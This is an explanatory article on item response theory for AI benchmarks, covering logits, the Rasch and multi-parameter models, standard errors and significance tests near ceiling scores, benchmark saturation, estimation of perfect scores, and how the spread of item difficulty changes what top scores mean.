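# What benchmark scores near the ceiling reveal about the underlying ability of AI systems

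## How is a test score related to ability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare AI systems. A system's score is the share of items it gets right. People who read scores usually care about an underlying ability, such as skill in mathematics or programming, which nobody can observe directly. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for inferring that ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and many large educational tests use it. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, compare a score to the height of the mercury in a thermometer. Anyone can read the height, but it counts as a temperature only because physicists understand how heat makes mercury expand.

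Suppose that system A scores 95% on a benchmark and system B scores 99%. A fails one item in 20 and B fails one in 100, so A fails five times as often, although their scores are only four percentage points apart. If two other systems score 50% and 54%, the gap is also four points, but the first fails only about 9% more often than the second.

Odds show differences between scores near the ceiling more clearly than percentages do. The odds of success are the chance of success, p, divided by the chance of failure, 1−p, so a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

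| Score | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 54% | 1.17 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 |

A and B are 1.65 logits apart, about ten times the distance between scores of 50% and 54%. Each additional logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.72. The logit scale has no upper limit, even though scores cannot exceed 100%.

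### From one parameter to three

So far the logit is only another way of writing a score. To connect it with ability takes a model of what happens when a system meets an item. The simplest is the Rasch model, or one-parameter model. It gives each system an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and sets the chance of a right answer at

P(right) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A system's chance of passing an item depends only on the difference between its ability and the item's difficulty. Difficulty here means the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of passing the item. A system whose ability is 2 logits above the item's difficulty passes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

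Rearranging the formula shows that the log-odds of success equal θ − b, which is why ability is measured in logits. If two systems attempt the same item, b cancels, so the difference between their log-odds equals the difference between their abilities, whether the item is easy or hard.

If every item on the benchmark were equally difficult, A and B would differ in ability by 1.65 logits, give or take sampling error. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so the same two scores correspond to a wider gap, and how much wider depends on the mix.

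The Rasch model assumes that the chance of passing rises equally steeply with ability on every item. The two-parameter model instead gives each item its own discrimination, a, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty: P(right) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). With a = 2, the system 2 logits above the item passes with probability 98% instead of 88%. An item with high discrimination separates systems sharply near its difficulty and hardly at all elsewhere. Discrimination can also be negative, which means that stronger systems do worse on the item. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, treat this as a sign of an unusual problem that good selection should have removed.

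A drawback of the extra parameter is that the log-odds difference between two systems now changes from item to item, because it equals *a* times their difference in ability. Truong and Koyejo recount that specialists in mental testing have disagreed about this for decades. Rasch's followers discard items whose discrimination differs too much from the rest, because they believe such items measure something different. Others keep the items and estimate *a* for each.

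Multiple-choice tests need one more adjustment, since a system that knows nothing will still pick the right option sometimes. The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c:

P(right) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With four options, c is about 0.25. If a = 1, the system 2 logits above the item passes with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.88, or 91%. This floor barely affects the comparison of A with B. On four-option items of equal difficulty, allowing for guessing lowers each system's estimated ability by about 0.3 logits but changes the gap between them only from 1.65 to 1.67. A cap on the top of the curve, such as the one a wrong answer key imposes, distorts comparisons of scores near the top far more.

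### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

The data are a table with a row for each system, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell. The systems' abilities and the items' difficulties are both unknown at the start.

Suppose three items have known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a system passes two of them. The standard estimate of its ability, θ, is the value that makes its answers most probable. Under the Rasch model, this is the value at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. At θ = 0.8, the chances of passing the three items are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2, so the estimate is 0.8. The estimate is the same whichever two items the system passed, because under this model the total number of passes contains all the information about ability in the answers. Under the two-parameter model, passes on highly discriminating items count for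 more, so a plain score loses some of that information.

The same reasoning applies to each item's column of results. If the systems' abilities are known, an item's difficulty is the value at which the expected number of systems passing it equals the number that did.

When neither the systems' abilities nor the item parameters are known, the statistician estimates them in turn. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe the classic procedure, which starts from a rough guess at the abilities, such as each system's number of right answers. The statistician fits the item parameters to that guess, refits the abilities to those parameters, and repeats both steps until a stopping rule is met. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a similar procedure for the two-parameter model and point out that it can settle on an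 answer that is not the best one available.

An item that every system passes does not help to rank them. Lowering the item's estimated difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate has no lower limit. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) made this point about language-processing tests, which include some items that every system passes and some that every system fails. Similarly, if a system passes every item, raising its estimated ability always improves the fit, so that estimate has no upper limit.

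Estimating everything at once also introduces a bias. Each added system has its own unknown ability, which must be estimated from its answers to the same limited set of items. Errors in these estimates affect the estimated difficulties, and testing more systems does not eliminate the problem. Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small in practice for benchmarks with more than about 100 items. For shorter tests, they prefer to remove the individual abilities from the calculation, either by using only each system's total score (possible only under the Rasch model) or by assuming that abilities follow some distribution and averaging over it.

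A shortage of test-takers is harder to fix. Large educational tests calibrate their items on big samples of people, whereas an AI benchmark may have answers from only tens or hundreds of distinct systems. Takayama and Shimizu warn that this can make item estimates much less precise. Asking one system the same question many times reduces the noise in that system's results but doesn't increase the number of test-takers.

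The table doesn't determine where zero lies on the ability scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and therefore every predicted probability too. Researchers therefore choose a zero, often by setting the average ability or the average difficulty to 0, or by fixing the difficulty of one reference item. If they set the average ability to 0, a system at θ = 0 has the average ability of the group that took the test, and adding stronger systems to the group will push it below zero even though the system hasn't changed.

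In the two-parameter model, the unit is arbitrary as well. Halving all the abilities and difficulties and doubling all the discriminations leaves the predictions unchanged. Setting the discrimination to 1 makes the unit a logit, but publications do this in different ways. Takayama and Shimizu multiply the discrimination by 1.702, an old convention that brings the logistic curve close to the normal curve of earlier test theory. For an item whose discrimination they report as 1, one unit of ability is therefore 1.702 logits. Comparing ability figures from two publications requires checking both conventions first.

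### From Danish reading tests to language models

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, began working on how test scores relate to ability because his test-takers had not all taken the same test. In 1951 the Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know whether extra teaching for poor readers had a lasting effect. The records covered 125 former pupils, but their teachers had moved them on to harder texts as they improved, so their results from different years could not be compared directly. In *The origin of the Rasch model*, Wright quotes Rasch's account of his solution. In January 1952 Rasch had about 500 schoolchildren read two or three of the texts each, which allowed him to compare the texts with one another.

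The version for right-or-wrong items followed in 1953. Rasch tried it on two intelligence tests. Raven's, a well-known test, fitted the model almost perfectly. The test then used by the Danish military did not, apparently because it mixed groups of items on quite different subjects. The military psychologists had a new test built within six months, in four separate parts. Rasch published the model in a book in 1960.

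In the United States, Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service had worked out much of the theory in the early 1950s, using normal curves. Allan Birnbaum replaced these with the logistic curve, which is easier to work with, and his chapters in a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick became the standard source for the two- and three-parameter models. Wide use required computers, and from the 1980s on, IRT spread to almost all large-scale educational assessment.

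Researchers began applying item response models to machine learning only recently. The 2016 work on language-processing tests still estimated question difficulty from human answers. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied the models to programs playing video games. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) showed on two language tasks that answers from a crowd of machine-learning systems could replace the human ones, at much lower cost. By August 2026, Rivera, Shah, Africa and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, had fitted item response models to the answers of 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks.

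### How common saturation is

The difference between 95% and 99% matters more if scores are bunched at the top on many benchmarks rather than a few. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how common this is across 60 widely used text benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated when its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top systems are indistinguishable but their scores aren't close to that level, the paper calls this stagnation.

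Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the sampling error of that gap, then converting the result to an index between 0 and 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the top five systems scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks they measured, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

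The figure of "nearly half" is less reliable than it looks. The index checks only the first condition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so LiveBench, where the leaders cluster around 79%, gets an index of 0.99 even though they still fail about a fifth of its items. The index also calculates sampling error from the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. Counting all 500 items of MATH-500 lowers its index from 0.92 to 0.14. When Akhtar and colleagues made that change for every benchmark, the ranking stayed similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation classes, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

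The leading models can still differ in ability when a benchmark is saturated in this sense. If the MATH-500 problems were all equally difficult, scores of 98.2% and 99.2% would be 0.82 logits apart in ability, about as far apart as scores of 50% and 69%. But with 500 problems, the gap is only about 1.4 times its sampling error, so it could be due to chance.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of whether it stayed useful. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend on its own was not statistically significant. Larger test sets had lower indices, partly because having more items reduces the sampling error, which lowers the index even if no score changes.

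Expert curation seemed to help, as benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, had resisted saturation despite long exposure. The groups still differed in age, though, which makes the comparison less certain. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation better than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Hiding the test data made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

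## How much does a score of 95% or 99% say about ability?

Systems A and B, which score 95% and 99%, are 1.65 logits apart if the items are equally difficult. How much to trust that figure depends on how precisely the test measures each system's ability. The usual measure of this precision is Fisher information, which the statistician R. A. Fisher defined as the reciprocal of the variance of an estimate (Baker and Kim, 2017, *The Information Function*). The standard error of an estimated ability is therefore about one over the square root of the information.

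### The information in an answer

Take one item under the two-parameter model, and write x = 1 for a pass and x = 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answer, is

x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p).

The chance of passing, p, rises with ability at the rate a·p(1 − p). Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to ability therefore leaves a(x − p), the discrimination times the difference between the actual and the expected result. Fisher information is the variance of this slope. A result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so the information in one item is

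I(θ) = a²p(1 − p).

Differentiating a second time gives −a²p(1 − p), so information is also the curvature of the log-likelihood. When it is large, the curve has a sharp peak, and abilities slightly to either side fit the answers clearly worse. If the answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed, their log-likelihoods add up, and so does their information:

I(θ) = Σ aᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

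*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to choose items for language models. An item gives the most information, a²/4, when the system's ability equals the item's difficulty and p is 50%. At p = 95% the item gives 19% of that maximum, and at p = 99% it gives 4%.

When a system is almost certain to pass an item, the result reveals little about its ability, because a more able system would pass about as often. Suppose a system is either 4 or 5 logits above an item. Its chance of passing is 98.2% or 99.3%, so a pass favors the higher ability by a factor of only 1.01. A failure would favor the lower ability by a factor of 2.7, but would happen less than 2% of the time. If the system is instead level with the item or 1 logit above it, its chance of passing is 50% or 73%. A pass then favors the higher ability by a factor of 1.5, a failure favors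 the lower one by a factor of 1.9, and both outcomes are common.

When a system's ability is well above an item's difficulty, higher discrimination (a) can reduce the information the item gives about that ability. For a system 2 logits above the item, the information is 0.10 if a = 1, 0.07 if a = 2 and 0.005 if a = 4, because the steeper curves have almost flattened out at that point.

Adding up the information from each item overstates the total if systems tend to fail related items together, such as several questions about the same passage. If the average correlation between results on pairs of items is just 0.01 at a fixed ability, 100 items provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and 1,000 items only as much as 91.

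### Standard errors near the ceiling

On a test of 100 equally difficult, independent items with a = 1, the information is 100p(1 − p).

| Score | Standard error of the score (points) | Logits per point | Standard error of ability (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.01 | 1.0 |

Scores are more precise near the ceiling, with a standard error of 1 point at 99% compared with 5 points at 50%. But a one-point difference in score corresponds to about 25 times as large a difference in ability at 99% as at 50%, so the standard error of the ability estimate is five times as large.

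Differences therefore may or may not be harder to detect near the ceiling, depending on whether they are measured in points or in ability. The next table compares pairs of systems that each took 100 such items.

| Scores compared | Gap in ability (logits) | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| 90% and 95% | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
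| 95% and 99% | 1.65 | 1.10 | 1.5 |

A difference is conventionally significant when the ratio in the last column reaches about 2, so 100 items are too few for any of these pairs. A gap of 4 or 5 points is still better evidence of a real difference near the top than in the middle, because it corresponds to a much larger gap in ability. Higher discrimination would not change the ratios, because with a = 2 on every item, the gaps in ability and their standard errors would both be half as large.

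The same gap in ability is harder to detect when scores are near the ceiling. If one system is 0.2 logits better than another, its score is 5 points higher when the weaker one scores 50%, but only 0.9 points higher at 95% and 0.2 points higher at 99%. The number of items needed to detect a given gap is inversely proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score as a proportion. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-logit gap at the 5% significance level, a benchmark needs about 1,600 items if the two scores lie on either side of 50%, about 8,300 at 95%, and about 40,000 at 99%. With 500 items, the size of MATH-500, a benchmark could reliably detect gaps of roughly 0.8 logits at 95% and 1.8 logits at 99%.

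### Error bars for a single score

The usual 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, with the standard error calculated from the score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this error bar on simulated evaluations of between 3 and 100 items, with true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Even with 100 items, the 95% error bar contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

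A nominal 95% error bar contains the true pass rate much less often near the ceiling than it does on average. A system with a true pass rate of 99% passes every item on a 100-item test 37% of the time. The calculated standard error is then zero, so the error bar shrinks to a single point at 100% and excludes the true rate. The error bar therefore contains the true rate in only 63% of such tests.

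Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. The Wilson interval includes every possible true pass rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that rate rather than from the score. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for single right-or-wrong scores, after simulating evaluations with 15 to 100 items. Both papers advise against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed answers. If a system passed every item, every resample is also perfect, so the bootstrap estimates no uncertainty.

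For 95 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 88.8% to 97.8%, which puts ability 2.1 to 3.8 logits above the difficulty of the items. For 99 out of 100, it runs from 94.6% to 99.8%, or 2.9 to 6.3 logits. With only one failure, the lower limit on ability is fairly firm, but the upper limit is very uncertain. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a more cautious standard method, also starts at 2.9 logits but extends to 8.3.

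### Is 99 out of 100 significantly better than 95?

Someone who has only the two scores must treat the results as independent. The 4-point gap is 1.7 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. That calculation relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful with only six failures in total. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It computes the probability that six failures would divide at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 if the systems were equally good. This probability is 0.21, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. In logits, the 95% interval for B's lead over A runs from −0.5 to 3.8, so B could be slightly weaker than A or far stronger.

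Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious with small samples and prefer to calculate the probability that one system is better. If we assume beforehand that each system's true pass rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the probability that B's true rate is higher than A's is 94%, or odds of about 16 to 1. That is decent evidence that B is better, though the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true pass rates on such items are 95% for A and 99% for B, a study needs about 280 items per system to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

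If both systems answered the same items, an evaluator can compare them item by item. The standard method is McNemar's test, which counts only the discordant items, those that one system passes and the other fails. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference in scores that such a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level:

2.80 × √(d/n),

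where n is the number of items and d is the share of them that are discordant. Systems that rarely disagree can therefore be separated at a smaller difference. Even so, a few hundred items may be too few. *PolyRoute* (2026), a 322-item benchmark in twelve languages, applied a stricter 1% significance level to its leaderboard. Its top five systems disagreed on only 3.6% of items on average, but the smallest detectable difference was still 3.6 points, and the largest gap between any two of them was 2.8 points.

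For A and B, only two patterns are possible. If A also failed the one item that B failed, there are four discordant items, all in B's favor, and the exact p-value is 0.125. If A passed that item, there are six, split 5 to 1 in B's favor, and the p-value is 0.22. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) points out that the exact test needs at least six discordant items to give a p-value below 0.05, and with only six, they must all favor the same system. Arawjo recommends the less conservative mid-p test, which gives 0.06 and 0.125 here, so neither pattern is significant under either test.

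Pairing also gives a direct estimate of the gap in ability. Under the Rasch model, if only one of the two systems passed an item, the odds that it was B are e^(θ_B − θ_A), even if the items vary in difficulty. A split of 5 to 1 in B's favor gives an estimate of ln 5, or 1.6 logits, while a split of 4 to 0 gives an infinite estimate. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether B's single failure is on an item that A passed or one that A also failed.

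Pairing helps most when the systems fail the same items, but near the ceiling there are few failures to share. If the true pass rates are 95% for A and 99% for B and their failures are unrelated, exactly one system fails on about 6% of items. That share can't fall below 4%, the difference between the two rates. Even if A failed every item that B failed, the number of items needed would fall by only about a third, from 280 to 190. For systems at 50% and 54%, the same overlap could reduce the number by a factor of 13.

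None of this shows that A and B are equally good. For the long-video questions, *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* warns that finding "no significant difference" on 200 items establishes very little. To show that two systems are practically equal, an evaluator has to rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin, which also requires many items.

### What a perfect score says

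In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), the model Kimi K2 Thinking correctly answered all 77 questions on an official LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is infinite for any perfect score. The information formula also gives no usable standard error, because the information is zero at p = 100%.

A perfect score still puts a lower bound on a system's ability. A system with a true pass rate of p passes all of 100 independent items with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is 5% at p = 97.05% and smaller at lower pass rates. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the pass rate is therefore about 97%. If the items are equally difficult and a = 1, this bound puts the system's ability at least 3.5 logits above the items' difficulty. Under the same assumptions, a perfect score on n items gives a bound of about ln(n/3) logits, which is 3.2 for the 77 LSAT questions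 and 5.8 for 1,000 items. Each tenfold increase in n raises the bound by about 2.3 logits.

A perfect score sets no corresponding upper bound on ability. Systems with true pass rates of 99.9% and 99.99% are 2.3 logits apart, but they would pass all 100 items with probabilities of 90% and 99%. A perfect score therefore hardly distinguishes them, and an improvement from the lower rate to the higher one would usually leave the score unchanged.

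*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* found a similar lack of change in scores on questions about Mexican regulations. On the 98 questions for which the supplied text contained the answer, Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 100%, with a Wilson interval from 96.2% to 100%. Replacing one Qwen model and one Claude model with their successors changed no result on any of these questions. That could mean that the newer models were no better at this task, or that the questions were too easy to show an improvement. Looking only at the 29 questions that the benchmark labeled as hard did not settle this, because eight of the eleven model runs passed all of them. Yet models answered only 16–36% of the 98 questions correctly without the supplied text, so the difficulty of the questions, and the meaning of a perfect score, depend on the conditions of the test.

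### Making the estimate finite

Psychometricians often need a finite ability estimate for a perfect score, if only to calculate a group's average. They get one by adding an assumption, usually a prior, which is a distribution describing which abilities are plausible before the test. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a curve that falls at high abilities and so has a peak. Hofmann and colleagues estimate the abilities of language models this way.

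Wright (1986), in *Bayes' Answer to Perfection*, expresses a prior belief about ability as imaginary answers. A belief given the weight of N answers adds N items whose difficulty matches the expected ability, half passed and half failed, so the combined score can never be perfect. Wright argues that giving someone a test implies that it suits them, and he counts this minimal belief as one answer. A system that passes all of 100 equally difficult items then has 100.5 passes and half a failure, so its estimated ability is ln(100.5/0.5), or 5.3 logits above the items. Wright's justification is weaker for AI benchmarks because evaluators often run old benchmarks on new models even when they expect scores near 100%.

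A second approach began as a correction for the tendency of maximum-likelihood estimates to lie too far from the middle of the test. *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory* (Warm, 1989) derives a weighted likelihood that removes the largest part of this bias. Under the one- and two-parameter models, the weight is the square root of the test's information. Since information falls toward zero at abilities far above the items' difficulty, the weighted likelihood always has a peak. *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability* (Magis and Verhelst, 2016) proves that the estimate is finite for any pattern of answers, including under the three-parameter model.

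Warm's method works well for scores that are neither zero nor perfect. Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, calculated its effect exactly for a 25-item test with difficulties spread evenly over about 5 logits. The correction removed the bias for these scores and was never larger than 0.23 logits, less than half the standard error. For perfect scores, Linacre used the uncorrected estimate for 24.7 out of 25, so these results do not support Warm's estimate for a perfect score.

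Warm's weighting, the square root of the information, is also a prior, known as the Jeffreys prior. Warm proved that his method is equivalent to estimating with this prior, and *A Note on Weighted Likelihood and Jeffreys Modal Estimation of Proficiency Levels* (Magis, 2015) extended the proof to models with more than two grades of answer. On 100 equal items, the weighting has exactly the same effect as Wright's single imaginary answer. It lowers the estimate for 99 out of 100 from 4.6 to 4.2 logits and gives 5.3 for a perfect score. The prior comes from the test's items and uses no knowledge of AI systems. At abilities far above the items' difficulty, its weight falls by about 40% with each additional logit, and if evaluators moved to harder items, the prior would move up with them.

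Others treat a perfect score as slightly less than perfect. *EXTRSC= extreme score correction for extreme measures*, a help page for Winsteps, a program that fits Rasch models, gives a default deduction of 0.3 points. Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, lists eight approaches, including taking the ability at which a perfect score has a 50% chance, and adding 1.65 standard errors to the estimate for a score with one failure. For a score of 100 out of 100 on equally difficult items, these choices give the following estimates.

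| Assumption | Estimated ability (logits above the items) |
|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | Infinite |
| Normal prior centered on the items, standard deviation 1 | 3.4 |
| Normal prior centered on the items, standard deviation 3 | 5.2 |
| A perfect score has a 50% chance | 5.0 |
| Warm's weighting, or one imaginary answer | 5.3 |
| Deduct 0.3 points | 5.8 |
| Estimate for 99 plus 1.65 standard errors | 6.3 |

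The answers are identical in every row, but the finite estimates span 2.9 logits, more than the distance between scores of 50% and 94%. The narrowest prior gives an estimate slightly below the 95% lower bound of 3.5. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) found the same sensitivity on a scale from 0% (ignorance) to 100% (mastery). In a reanalysis of LSAT data, people with perfect scores had estimated abilities of 67%, 75% or 100%, depending on the estimation method.

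The influence of a prior normally fades as data accumulate, but not when every answer is correct. If the system passed 1,000 equally difficult items instead of 100, the narrow normal prior would give 5.2 logits and Warm's method 7.6, so the gap between them would grow from 1.9 to 2.4 logits. In the 1986 paper, Wright's "sensible answer" to a perfect score was to "give harder items", and the formulas were for cases where that was inconvenient.

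## How does the spread of question difficulty change what a score means?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that all items on a test are equally difficult. When difficulties vary, converting a score into an ability requires a curve for the whole test.

### The expected score curve

A system's expected score at a given ability is the average of its chances of passing each item. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) gives an example with four items, which a test-taker of ability 1 would pass with probabilities of 0.73, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.62. These add up to 2.61 expected passes, or an expected score of 65%. Repeating the calculation at every ability produces the expected score curve.

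If all the items are identical, the test's curve of score against ability has the same S shape as each item's curve. If difficulties vary, the items' curves rise at different points on the ability scale, so their average rises more gradually. Baker notes that the average can even plateau in the middle, where the score hardly changes as ability increases.

Two hypothetical tests each have 100 items, all with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. On Test A, every item has difficulty 0. On Test B, 90 items have difficulty −4 and 10 have difficulty +4. Test B is an extreme case, but *STEM* (2025) found that six benchmarks tended toward this kind of split between easy and hard items. The table shows the ability a system needs for its expected score to reach each level.

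| Expected score | Ability on Test A | Ability on Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −3.78 |
| 80% | 1.39 | −1.92 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.12 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.01 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6.20 |

Going from 90% to 95% takes 0.75 logits of ability on Test A and 2.9 on Test B. A system that scores 90% on Test B already passes 99.4% of the easy items but only 5% of the hard ones. Nearly all further gains must come from the ten hard items, which are about 3 logits above its ability. To score 95%, it must pass half of them, which requires an ability of about 4. Test B's curve is flattest near 90%, where a rise from 89% to 91% takes 1.75 logits, compared with 0.22 on Test A.

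### Why spread reduces precision at a given score

When all discriminations are 1, a test's information is the sum of p(1 − p) over its items. Let p̄ be the average of the n chances of passing, which is the expected score, and let Var(p) be their variance. The average of p² equals p̄² + Var(p), so

I(θ) = Σpᵢ − Σpᵢ² = n[p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)].

If all the items share some other discrimination a, the right-hand side is multiplied by a². The term p̄(1 − p̄) depends only on the score. The variance is zero when the items are equally difficult and grows as the system's chances of passing them differ more, so at the same score, a wider spread means less information.

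At a score of 95%, the information on Test A is 100 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75. On Test B, a system with that score passes 99.97% of the easy items and 50.3% of the hard ones. The variance of these pass rates across items is 0.022, which reduces the information to about 2.5. The standard error of ability is therefore 0.46 logits on Test A and 0.63 on Test B.

If the system took the same items again, its score would vary less on Test B, with a standard error of 1.6 points compared with 2.2 on Test A. The usual formula for the standard error omits the variance term and would give 2.2 for both tests. That figure is right if an evaluator treats the items as a random sample from a larger pool, but too high for Test B if the items are fixed. The ability estimate is still less precise on Test B because a given error in the score corresponds to a larger error in ability than on Test A.

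The identity also sets a minimum for the gap in ability between two scores. With a = 1, the slope of the expected score curve equals the information divided by n, so a spread of difficulty can only flatten the curve at any given score. Expected scores of 95% and 99% are at least 1.65 logits apart on any Rasch test, and exactly 1.65 only if all the items are equally difficult. The Epoch Capabilities Index, an ability scale that the research group Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks, allows for this flattening by estimating a separate slope for each benchmark.

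### The trade-off between range and precision

A score of 95% corresponds to an ability of 2.9 logits on Test A and 4.0 on Test B, so comparing the tests at the same score means comparing systems of different ability. An evaluator choosing a test for a particular system needs to compare the tests at the same ability. The next table does this and adds Test C, whose 100 items have difficulties spread evenly from −4 to +4.

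| Ability | Information, Test A | Information, Test B | Information, Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | 22.5 | 6 |
| 0 | 25 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 11 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

At ability 0, Test A gives 25 units of information, the most that 100 Rasch items can give, while Test B gives only 1.8. At ability 6, the expected score on Test A is already 99.8%, and Test B gives about four times as much information as Test A. The standard errors at that ability are about 1 logit on Test B and 2 on Test A. Test A is more precise for abilities between about −2 and 3.7, and Test B is more precise outside that range.

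No set of item difficulties can give the highest precision at every ability level. Under the Rasch model, an item's information is the slope of the curve relating ability to the probability of a correct answer. That probability rises from 0 to 1, so the item's total information across all ability levels is always 1. Changing an item's difficulty moves this information along the scale without adding to it. A designer with 100 items therefore has 100 units of information to concentrate near one ability level or spread over many.

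The best spread of question difficulty depends on the purpose of the test. For a screening test, which only has to separate test-takers just below a cutoff from those at or above it, Baker recommends clustering the difficulties as closely as possible around the cutoff. For a test that must cover a wide range of abilities, Baker recommends spreading them evenly and as widely as is practical. Making precision equal across the whole range takes extra questions at both ends and leaves overall precision low.

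*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at an even spread of difficulty, but by assuming that two systems differ by a known average amount across the difficulty scale and that nobody knows where on the scale the difference lies. Under those assumptions, only an even spread guarantees a score difference at least as large as that average. But an evaluator comparing the strongest systems has some idea where they differ, which is a reason to include more hard items than an even spread would.

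### Scores above 95% depend on a few hard items

A system that scores above 95% fails mostly on the hardest items. At 95% on Test B, the ten hard items account for 4.97 of the 5 expected failures and about 99% of the information, so the test is effectively only ten items long for a system at this level. Even on Test C, the hardest 25 items supply about 80% of the information at that score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that a benchmark's ability to distinguish competing systems depends disproportionately on items whose difficulty remains close to the frontier.

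The number of hard items and their difficulty can therefore considerably change what top scores mean. The table below shows the gap in ability between expected scores of 95% and 99% on five 100-item tests, all with a = 1.

| Difficulties | Gap in ability (logits) |
|---|---|
| All equal (Test A) | 1.65 |
| Spread evenly from −4 to +4 (Test C) | 1.8 |
| 90 at −4, 10 at +4 (Test B) | 2.2 |
| 96 at −4, 4 at +4 | 4.7 |
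| 96 at −4, 4 at +8 | 8.5 |

An even spread of difficulty barely increases the gap in ability between a 95% score and a 99% score, because a system that scores 95% on Test C already has an ability above the difficulty of the hardest item. The gap is much larger on the last two tests because scores plateau between 95% and 99%. A system can score 95% by passing nearly all of the easy items, but to reach 99% it also has to pass three of the four hard ones. Making those four items harder would increase the gap without limit.

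The two scores alone therefore give the minimum gap in ability, assuming the Rasch model holds, but not the maximum. Knowing the items' difficulties would determine the gap, but difficulty estimates depend on other systems' results. Suppose that the best system passes all 96 easy items and three of the four hard ones, while every other system fails all four hard items. Raising the estimates of the hard items' difficulties and of the best system's ability by the same amount always improves the fit, so the results can't show whether the best system is 5 logits ahead or 50.

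Gaps in difficulty also make progress harder to track. Sun and colleagues prove that if a system improves only at difficulties where a benchmark has no items, no number of repeated runs can detect the improvement. Eight of the 25 benchmarks they examined had a gap covering at least a tenth of the range between their easiest and hardest items.

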